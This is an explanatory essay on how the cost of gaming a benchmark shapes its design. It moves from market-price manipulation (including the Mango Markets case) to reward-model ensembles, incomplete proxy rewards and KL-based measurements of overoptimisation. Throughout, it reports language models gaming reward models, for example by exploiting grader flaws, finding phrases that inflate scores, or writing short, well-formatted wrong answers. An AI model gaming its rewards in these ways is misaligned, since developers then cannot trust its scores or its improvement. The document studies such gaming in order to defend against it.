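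Now suppose that distorting a price costs F, whatever the size of the distortion. The trader can raise the mean by adding 5 to a single price, which costs F. Raising the median still requires distorting three prices, which costs 3F, so the median costs more to move.

Hernando-Veciana calls a benchmark symmetric if it equals the centre of the prices whenever they are symmetric. No symmetric benchmark does better than the mean under the quadratic cost or the median under the fixed cost. With the quadratic cost, the cheapest way to move the mean by 1 is to raise every price by 1. This also moves every other symmetric benchmark by 1, so none can cost more than 5k to move. With the fixed cost, the trader can move the median by raising one price to 101 and two prices to 102. The five prices are then symmetric around 101, so every symmetric benchmark moves to 101 and none can cost more than 3F to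 move. The general proof uses the same argument for any convex cost and for any symmetric distribution of prices with a single peak.

When fixed and variable costs both matter, the best benchmark can be a trimmed mean, which leaves out an equal share of the highest and lowest prices. The table shows the minimum cost of raising each benchmark by 1 in the five-price example.

| Cost of distorting one price by q | Mean | Mean of the middle three | Median |
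|---|---|---|---|
| q² | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| q² + 10 | 32.50 | 36.75 | 33 |
| q² + 20 | 45 | 58 | 63 |
| 1, whatever the distortion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| √q | 2.24 | 3.46 | 3 |

With a cost of q² + 10, the cheapest way to move the mean is to raise two prices by 2.5 each. To move the mean of the middle three, the trader has to raise three prices by 1.5 each, because the benchmark leaves out one of them.

Hernando-Veciana shows that, for a large number of equal prices and a target shift of Δ, the best share to trim from each end is ½(1 − marginal cost/average cost). Both costs are for a distortion of 2Δ, and the average cost is the total cost divided by the size of the distortion. If distorting a price by q costs q² + 10 and the target shift is 1, the marginal cost is 4 and the average cost is 14/2 = 7, so the best share is about 21%. At this share, the cheapest manipulation raises half of the prices by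 2Δ, which leaves the full set of prices symmetric around the target. As the fixed cost grows, the best share rises toward one half, and the trimmed mean approaches the median. If the fixed cost in this example is below 4, no trimmed mean is harder to move than the ordinary mean.

This formula requires the undistorted prices to be nearly identical. Hernando-Veciana considers this realistic on blockchains, where trading bots quickly remove price differences. The analysis also leaves out how accurately each benchmark measures noisy prices when nobody has manipulated them.

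Prices that are cheap to distort should get less weight. With convex costs and no fixed cost, the best weights are proportional to the marginal cost of distorting each price by the target shift. Suppose distorting one price by q costs 4q² and distorting another by q costs q². Raising their ordinary mean by 1 costs 3.2, because the trader mostly distorts the price that is cheaper to move. If the first price gets four times the weight of the second, the cost rises to 5. When only fixed costs matter, the best benchmark is a weighted median, with weights proportional to those costs. If the ratio of fixed to variable costs differs between prices, the best benchmark is still unknown.

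### When larger distortions become cheaper

Earlier work on financial contracts assumed that manipulation has convex costs. Baldauf, Frei and Mollner (2022), in *Principal Trading Arrangements*, study a client who hires a dealer to trade a large position. They show that basing the dealer's price on the volume-weighted average over a period can be optimal, but basing it on the closing price generally cannot be. The five-price example suggests why. With quadratic costs, it costs k to move the last price by 1, but 5k to move the mean of all five prices by 1. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, find that the volume-weighted average is also the best linear unbiased benchmark when its administrator cannot detect or deter traders who split their trades.

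Hernando-Veciana shows that the cost of moving a price is concave when the price comes from a common type of automated market maker. This type of market maker is a program that holds a pool of two assets, trades with anyone, and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $100. The price of a token is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens, which is $1. Ignoring fees, a trader who adds $100 receives 50 tokens, and the price becomes 200/50 = $4. Adding another $100 raises it to $9. The first $100 raises the price by $3 and the second by $5.

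The trader can later sell the tokens back and recover almost everything except the trading fees, if nobody else trades in the meantime. Under Hernando-Veciana's formula, these fees have a ceiling, which is about $6,000 for a pool that holds $1 million and charges 0.3%. In that pool, quadrupling the price costs about $3,000 and multiplying it by a hundred costs about $5,400.

The order records in the SEC's complaint suggest a similar pattern on an exchange used in the Mango Markets case. The trader first bought about 260,000 tokens for $26,000, paying at most 13.6 cents each. Half a minute later, the trader bought 25 tokens at 45.5 cents each, for about $11. Presumably hardly anyone was offering tokens at prices in between. The trader spent another $10,600 at 45.5 cents over about the next 15 minutes, which may have helped keep the price there.

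With concave costs, the cheapest way to move a mean is to distort a few prices by a lot, so some trimming helps even if there is no fixed cost. The last row of the table shows this for a cost of √q, where the best benchmark under the formula trims a quarter of the prices from each end. In deeper pools, the variable cost matters more relative to the fixed cost, so the best benchmark trims less. In very shallow pools, it is close to the median.

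Hernando-Veciana uses these results to explain why traditional finance mostly uses means and decentralised finance mostly uses medians. Traders in decentralised finance can take out flash loans, which they repay within the same transaction, so large trades cost them little, but they may have to pay a lot to control the order of transactions. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not estimate either cost, and Mango Markets used a mean despite being decentralised.

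### From prices to graders

Developers training a language model can score each answer with several reward models (an ensemble) and combine the scores. Each score corresponds to a price, and distorting it means raising it without improving the answer. Hernando-Veciana writes only about prices, so applying the results to reward models is an inference.

Suppose the language model can raise one grader's scores as far as it likes once it finds a certain phrase. The cost of gaming that grader is then mostly fixed, as with other reusable loopholes. The median should protect better than the mean, because the model would have to find a flaw in most of the graders. If each grade instead gets steadily harder to inflate the further it is raised, the mean should protect better.

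A model in training gains only from higher grades, whereas a trader may profit from moving a price either way. The designer can therefore use a lopsided rule, such as taking the lowest grade, which researchers call worst-case optimization. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of rules between the mean and the minimum. The combined grade is −β times the logarithm of the average of e^(−r/β), where r is each grader's grade. It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is close to zero. A simplified version of the formula subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which is another common rule.

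The next table applies the earlier cost assumptions to five graders who start with equal grades. Its last column shows how much the combined grade falls if one grader mistakenly scores a good answer 5 points too low.

| Rule | Cost of inflating by 1, quadratic | Cost of inflating by 1, fixed | Fall after one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5k | F | 1 |
| Median | 3k | 3F | 0 |
| Minimum | 5k | 5F | 5 |
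| Hahami and colleagues' formula, β = 1 | 5k | 4F | 3.4 |

The minimum is at least as hard to inflate as the mean and the median under both types of cost. But it loses information, because a single harsh grader can give a good answer a low score.

### Experiments with several reward models

Researchers have compared these rules without measuring the cost of inflating each grader's grades, so their experiments test the prediction only indirectly. The clearest support is for the claim that the mean is weak. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. For each prompt, they sampled up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest combined grade, a method called best-of-n.

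When the training labels were accurate, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all worked well. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the true reward as the number of answers grew, but the other two rules did not. This fits the prediction that a flaw in one grader can make selection by the mean fail. The variance penalty makes such a flaw much less useful to exploit. With the penalty weight of 0.5 that worked best in these tests, inflating one of five equal grades by 5 raises the mean by 1 but adds 4 to the variance, so the combined grade falls by 1.

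In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the problem but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also describes models that, when trained on an ensemble's mean, quickly find answers that fool some graders but not others.

The evidence on the minimum is mixed. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared training on the lowest grade with training on the highest and found that overrating answers did much more harm than underrating them, probably because training pushes a model towards overrated answers but only passes over underrated ones. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found the minimum worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

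Eisenstein and colleagues also had to solve a problem that does not arise with prices. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers have no fixed zero point, so one model may grade every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another model does. Such an offset doesn't affect how the mean ranks the answers, but it can change their order under the median or the minimum. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that pulled the grades towards a common level.

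Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared six rules for choosing answers to school mathematics problems, but did not test the median. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Five of the rules picked one answer by combining the grades of five judges, and the sixth used only the best single judge. The mean picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems and the minimum for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. None of the rules was reliably better than the mean. The minimum overstated the quality of the chosen answers more than the mean did, which goes against the prediction for fixed costs.

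This is a weak test of that prediction, because the small model was not trained to exploit the judges, and an answer that exploits a rare flaw would seldom appear among only 32 answers. Coste and colleagues searched much harder, and in their experiment the choice of rule mattered when the labels were noisy.

### Flaws that graders share

In Hernando-Veciana's model, the manipulator bears a separate cost for each price. If a single trick fools all five graders, the model being trained has to find it only once, and the mean, median and minimum all rise together, so the median loses its advantage over the mean.

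Eisenstein and colleagues found tricks of this kind. Models trained to write factually accurate summaries made them too short, models trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Every grader in the ensemble tended to reward these habits. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed for the final stage of training, presumably because the separately pretrained members shared fewer flaws.

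Afrin and Shihab express the problem as an effective number of judges. If J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges never makes the panel worth more than two. In one of their tests, four real judges were worth about 1.5.

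Adding graders can therefore leave the main weakness in place. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training on its average leads to the model that scores best on that biased average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The logarithm drops steeply as a probability nears zero, so a single judge that gave "Yes" a very low probability could have pulled the average down sharply. The model being trained had therefore probably learned to get high scores from all four.

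Designers cannot detect a flaw that all the judges share by looking for disagreement among them. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can tell from the grades alone whether an answer is really better or every judge overrates it by the same amount. Designers need an outside check, such as comparing mathematics answers with known solutions. Another reward model is a less reliable check. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different model families and found that the models' grades had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

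## Rewards that leave out part of the goal: why diminishing returns matter and convex costs do not suffice

A reward that leaves out part of the designer's goal can fail even when every measurement behind it is accurate. If a city judges its schools on mathematics results alone, a school may replace music lessons with mathematics lessons. Its pupils really do learn more mathematics, but they learn less music.

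*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation. A person values L features of the world, and the true reward rises with each of them. Increasing any feature uses up a shared resource, so the features can't all increase without limit. Each feature also has a lower bound. An AI system changes the world step by step to raise a proxy reward, which includes fewer than L of the features and rises with each one it includes.

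Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If a missing feature were still above its bound, the system could raise the proxy reward by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resource on one that the proxy counts. The state would therefore not be final.

One of their examples is a content recommender with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The true reward is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a true reward of about 14.1. In the researchers' simulations,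 the true reward rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever two features the proxy contained.

### A worked example

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, forthcoming) gives a simpler case with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true reward is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The true reward is highest with about 3.32 of each feature, for a total of about 6.64.

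Suppose the system starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of resource. It first spends the remaining 4 units on x, then gives up y to get more x. The last column of the table shows the true reward if both features have diminishing returns, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before.

| x | y | True reward x + y | True reward √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.46 |
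| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.41 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 3.04 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.06 |

The true reward rises and then falls, much as it does when developers optimise too hard against a learned reward model. By the end, x + y is 29% below its starting value. With diminishing returns the loss is about 40%, because the system also gives up the first units of y, which were worth the most.

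The resource cost in this example is convex, since each further unit of x uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The first unit of y that the system gives up yields 0.42 of x, the second yields 0.17 and the third 0.08. The system makes all three trades anyway, because its reward doesn't count the y it gives up. The gaming cost is therefore zero in terms of anything the system is trying to keep. The steep resource cost only means that the system destroys more y for each small gain in x.

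Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each unit of resource used would not protect y. The system might stop raising x sooner, but it would still cut y to zero, because y uses the resource and adds nothing to the reward. To protect y, the designer has to penalize the loss of y itself. With a reward of x − (3 − y)², for example, the system stops at about x = 3.73 and y = 2.75, where x + y is 6.48. But the designer can use this reward only if they can already measure y.

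### When leaving something out does harm

Driving a feature to its minimum is not always bad. In Neth's example, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy also maximises the true reward, because a unit of y is always worth more than the unit of x it replaces.

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, optimisation becomes harmful when trades between features are worthwhile at first but later stop being so. This suggests that the features have either decreasing marginal utility or increasing opportunity cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in a quantity called sensitivity, which is the true reward gained from a small increase in a feature, divided by the resource that increase uses. In Neth's first example, where the true reward is x + y, the sensitivity of x halves with each unit, entirely because the resource cost is convex. Convex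 costs therefore help to make the proxy fail in this model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for maximising any incomplete proxy to push the true reward below any chosen level, provided that the missing features can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every reward level u, the set of all states that meet the resource limit and give a true reward of at least u, ignoring the features' lower bounds, is compact. Roughly, continuing in any one direction must eventually either break the limit or bring the true reward below u.

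Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the missing features may not be able to fall far enough. In the first example, the condition holds, but a system that starts at (2, 2) raises x + y from 4 to 4.25. (With diminishing returns, the same move would lower the true reward from 2.83 to 2.06.)

The condition is too strong because it excludes any true reward with a floor. Every state within the resource limit then lies above the floor, and each feature can decrease without limit among those states. Proxies can still fail when the true reward has a floor. For example, passing x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with a floor and a ceiling, gives the true reward a floor without changing the order of the states, so (4.25, 0) is still worse than (3, 3).

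Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every state with the highest possible true reward has at least one missing feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy can't lead to any of those states. Under Actual Balance, some missing feature is above its minimum at the start, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then ends in a state worse than the starting one. In the example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Neither condition can be used to tell how soon the harm begins, because the theorems describe only where the process ends.

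Some readers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper have objected that its assumptions guarantee the problem. Increasing any feature raises both the true reward and resource use, so a system that has used up the resource can improve one feature only by giving up another. In practice, many things people value rise and fall together, and a single action often affects several of them. A system may need considerable skill to raise one without the others.

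This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. But the difficulty of separating the features is a gaming cost, and it probably falls as systems become more capable, just as the step-counting gadget made false steps easier to produce.

### Diminishing returns in the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to require the system to leave features missing from the proxy unchanged. In Neth's example, it would then stop at (3.58, 3), with 99% of the best possible true reward. The second is for the designer to keep replacing the proxy as sensitivities change. Neth objects that designers use proxies because they can't measure all of these things, and suggests stopping the system when the true reward starts to fall. That requires knowing only whether the true reward is rising or falling, but even this can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed.

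Designers can also build diminishing returns into every term of the reward. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues for this using the example of a robot that doesn't know which of two reward functions is correct. One rewards each turn the robot spends in a left-hand square, and the other rewards each turn in a right-hand square. If both give a constant reward per turn, the robot maximises its expected reward by going to the square that is more likely to be the rewarded one and staying there, however small the difference in probability. If each further turn in a square adds slightly less reward, the robot does best by repeatedly returning to both squares.

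The rate at which returns diminish matters. Suppose the robot has 100 turns, puts 60% probability on the left-hand square and can switch squares without losing time.

| Total reward for n turns in the correct square | Turns on the left | Turns on the right |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 0 |
| √n | 69 | 31 |
| ln n | 60 | 40 |

A comment under Armstrong's post points out that the correct rate may be hard to infer and that a wrong one can cause a milder form of the original problem.

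A convex resource cost can also produce balance, but only among features the reward includes. If the reward in Neth's example puts 80% of its weight on x and 20% on y, the system ends at (4, 2). With 90% on x it ends at (4.17, 1), and with 95% or more y falls to zero. If the limit were x + y ≤ 6 instead, any weight above 50% on x would take y to zero. Convex costs reduce the effect of wrong weights, but not when a feature's weight is close to zero.

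Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested concave rewards in small grid worlds. They used concavity to balance several scores, though developers also use it to flatten a single reward model's score, for example with a log-sigmoid. The version that did best overall changed each positive score z to ln(z + 1) and each negative score z to 1 − e^(−z), and the agent maximised the sum of the results. Scores of 4 and −2 sum to 2, as do two scores of 1, but after this transformation the first pair sums to −4.8 and the second to 1.4.

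The agent had a main task, such as delivering bottles, and a separate score that penalised side effects, such as dropping them. A hidden true reward included larger penalties for lasting damage, and the table shows its average over 5,000 training episodes. The threshold rule prioritises raising the side-effect score to a set level.

| Task | Plain sum | Concave sum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
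| Carrying breakable bottles | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Carrying unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Passing through doors | −0.47 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Pushing a box aside | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

The concave sum did better than the plain sum on three of the four tasks, but it was sensitive to units. Multiplying the side-effect score by 10 raised the concave sum's result on the box task from −10.29 to 10.92, while multiplying the score by 100 lowered the result with breakable bottles from 6.54 to −3.49. Smith and colleagues suggest that balancing several objectives may also reduce the pressure to game any one of them, but they did not test this.

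### Favouring the worst-served objective

A reward that adds up its parts can fail even when it includes the most important feature. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the correctness reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn two points out of three. Its average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after.

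Applying a concave function to each part of the reward before adding them doesn't help when each part is either 0 or 1. Any function matches a straight line at two points, so the sum still treats the parts as interchangeable. To get diminishing returns, the designer has to apply the concave function to each part's average over many answers, or combine the parts in some way other than adding.

Yuan and colleagues used averages that give more weight to rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or have stopped improving. Accuracy rose to 60.7%, but only 70% of answers were in the required format, compared with 94% under fixed weights. Accuracy rose less with two other training algorithms, from 52.5% to 57.2% and from 54.3% to 57.8%, so the collapse under fixed weights was partly due to the algorithm.

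*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) changes how the parts combine. It rescales each objective's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the answers to the same prompt. It then combines them with the soft minimum that Hahami and colleagues used for several graders, though here the scores measure different qualities. The paper writes k for 1/β. At k = 1, scores of 2 and −2 combine to −1.3, while two scores of 0 combine to 0. A larger k brings the result closer to the lowest score.

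They trained models on medical questions, using a judge model that marked each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own criteria. The table shows averages over five training runs, at each run's best point and at the end of training.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean, best | Mean, final | Soft minimum, best | Soft minimum, final |
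|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.214 | 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 | 0.042 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum helped most late in training, when the models trained on the mean had lost much of their earlier progress. The researchers chose k at the 7-billion size, partly for good results at the end of training, so the results at the other two sizes are better evidence. At 7 billion, a model trained on a single overall grade from the judge finished at 0.160, slightly ahead of the soft minimum.

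Favouring the lowest score can give extra weight to the least reliable one. When Montero and colleagues corrupted one criterion with random errors, the strict minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times.

### Targets instead of maximisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that more of a counted feature always raises the proxy reward. A reward with a target level for the feature doesn't satisfy this assumption. Homeostasis keeps quantities such as an animal's body temperature near a set-point, and some researchers build rewards in the same way. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes a reward of β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁), where D is the distance from the set-point and β is a constant. These rewards add up to β times the net reduction in distance, so an agent gains nothing by making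 itself hungry in order to eat.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), the goal is to minimise the expected distance from the set-point, raised to a power of at least 1. With a power of 2, the penalty for deviating is convex in both directions.

In Neth's example, a system that earns the most reward by keeping x at 3 has no reason to leave (3, 3). A target of 4 leaves at most 2 units of y, and a target of 4.2 leaves at most 0.7. The target protects y only if the designer sets it low enough, and even then the system has no reason to preserve y. If x fluctuates, the system might sacrifice y to build up a reserve of x.

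Stating a target doesn't ensure that a language model will keep to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave models simple text-based tasks, such as keeping two quantities near their targets or gathering two goods with diminishing returns. The models often did well at first, then began to maximise a single quantity without limit, and usually did not recover. The rewards were only shown to the models as text after each action, so the experiment doesn't show how models would behave after training on them.

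### Features nobody listed

Diminishing returns can't protect a feature that is missing from the reward. The theorem applies to every continuous proxy that rises with each feature it counts, including the concave sums and the soft minimum. Add a third feature, z, to Neth's example, and let the limit be 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 30. The best state has 3.32 of each feature, for a total of 9.97. A system that maximises √x + √y ends with 3.86 each of x and y and no z, for a total of 7.72. It balances the two listed features but gives up 3.32 units of z to gain about half a unit each of x and y. Armstrong thinks a closely related problem, in which the correct reward function is not among the candidates, is probably the most important one to solve.

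A designer can protect features that the reward leaves out only indirectly, by penalizing change in general. The KL penalty does this for language models, whichever qualities of their answers change. But it also penalizes improvements, and the size of the penalty need not match the harm, as in the earlier example of a grader that overrates rare bad answers.

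## Optimising against a learned reward model: the measured curve of score against effort

How well a KL penalty deters gaming depends on how far a language model has to move from its reference policy to raise its score by a given amount, and on how much of that increase reflects no real improvement. Researchers have measured both for learned reward models, usually with KL divergence as the measure of effort.

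The divergence is convenient because it applies to any method of changing a model's answers. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the new model and comparing the probabilities that the new and original models assign to them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A small divergence also suggests that the model has kept most of its original abilities, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024).

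### The least effort a given gain requires

An optimiser can increase the KL divergence from the reference policy through changes that don't affect the score, so it helps to know the minimum divergence needed for a given gain in score. Let X be an answer's score minus the reference policy's average score, and let K be the smallest KL divergence at which a new policy can have an average X of m.

Take any number λ and build a comparison policy. Multiply the reference probability of each answer by e^(λX), then divide by the average of e^(λX) so that the probabilities sum to one. (The best policy under a KL penalty has this same form.) For any new policy whose average X is m, comparing the logarithms of the probabilities gives

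K = D + λm − log E[e^(λX)].

Here E is the average under the reference policy, and D is the KL divergence of the new policy from the comparison policy. D is never negative, so K is at least λm − log E[e^(λX)] for every λ. The strongest of these bounds is the supremum of the expression over λ. If the comparison policy has an average X of m, using it as the new policy makes D zero, so K equals this bound.

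If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, log E[e^(λX)] equals λ²σ²/2. The expression λm − λ²σ²/2 is highest at λ = m/σ², where it equals m²/(2σ²). Raising the average score by 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations therefore requires at least 0.5, 2 and 8 nats, respectively.

Equivalently, moving K nats from the reference policy can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that this limit also holds for other score distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. No training algorithm can exceed the limit, because for a given K it depends only on the scores of the reference policy's answers.

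The minimum cost is convex for every distribution of scores. For each λ, the bound is a straight line in m, and the minimum cost is the highest of these lines at each m, so it curves upwards or stays straight. But the curve can be nearly straight. For the earlier grader that overrates one answer in a thousand, raising the share of those answers to a half takes 2.8 nats, and raising it from there to 100% takes another 4.1, about one and a half times as much. With normal scores, the second half of any gain takes three times as many nats as the first. With heavy-tailed errors, the minimum cost can be close to zero even for large gains.

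### The arithmetic of best-of-n

Best-of-n changes a model's answers without training it. We can find its KL divergence by ranking each answer by the fraction u of reference answers that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over that density, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

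The table compares this divergence with the minimum for the same gain, assuming normal scores.

| Answers drawn | KL, in nats | Average gain, in σ | Least KL for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 5.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 7.42 |

Best-of-n uses KL efficiently, but the number of answers it needs grows much faster than the KL. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the expected best score by almost one standard deviation, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 0.6 and takes 9,000 more draws. The same arithmetic applies to a company that tests several private variants of a model and publishes the best.

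Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many researchers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers and the grader scores one higher. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns that answer. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to draw the same answer twice, as with long pieces of text.

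### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as the score rises. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's and the gold model's scores.

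One example in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 sampling with a small proxy selected "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

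- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly it bends downwards. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

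Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold reward declines more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. With reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

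A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), later researchers found a similar decline in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before.

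### Where KL misleads

Reinforcement learning used a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise. A change in style that affects neither reward model's score still adds to the divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little to it.

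The shape of the gaming cost also depends on the unit used to measure it. In the runs without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and the proxy reward eventually grew roughly with the square root of the KL. The proxy reward therefore grew about linearly with the number of steps. The cost was convex in nats but close to linear in training steps, so a developer who limits only the length of training cannot rely on the convexity.

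Logged KL values also need careful interpretation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. If the KL between whole answers were that small, it could explain a fall of only about 8 percentage points. The logged figures are therefore probably per-token averages, which add up to a larger divergence over a long answer.

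A large divergence from the reference policy does not mean that the score is false. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, then optimised a language model against it without a KL penalty. The language model moved far from the reference policy but still gave high-quality answers.

### How far the preference data can support optimisation

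Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each answer is relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of answers, and a policy then uses these comparisons to choose a relevant answer. K is the largest KL divergence allowed between this policy and a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

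σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

When K is the smaller of the two terms, the formula reduces to the ceiling of σ√(2K) derived above. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no evidence that any other answer is better than average, so at best the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws. The highest of N such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula allows for choosing an average answer instead.

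The probability p stands for how well comparisons made for one prompt help with another. If p is 1%, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.3σ. Using 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, less than doubles that limit, to 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues also study a design that compares every pair among √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking. They show that when the budgets are large, its gain is at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the upper bound. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the form of the result, but it may require more data before it applies.

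They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The comparisons came from up to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

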